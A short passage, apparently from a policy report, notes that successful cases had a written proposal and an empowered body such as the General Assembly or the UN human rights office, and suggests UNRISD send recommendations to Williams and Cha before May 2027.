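The successful cases all had a written proposal and a body with the authority or staff to act on it. That body was the General Assembly for the Compact and is the UN human rights office for the project launched on 8 July. UNRISD could still publish recommendations from April and send them to Williams and Cha before May 2027 without needing a government's permission.
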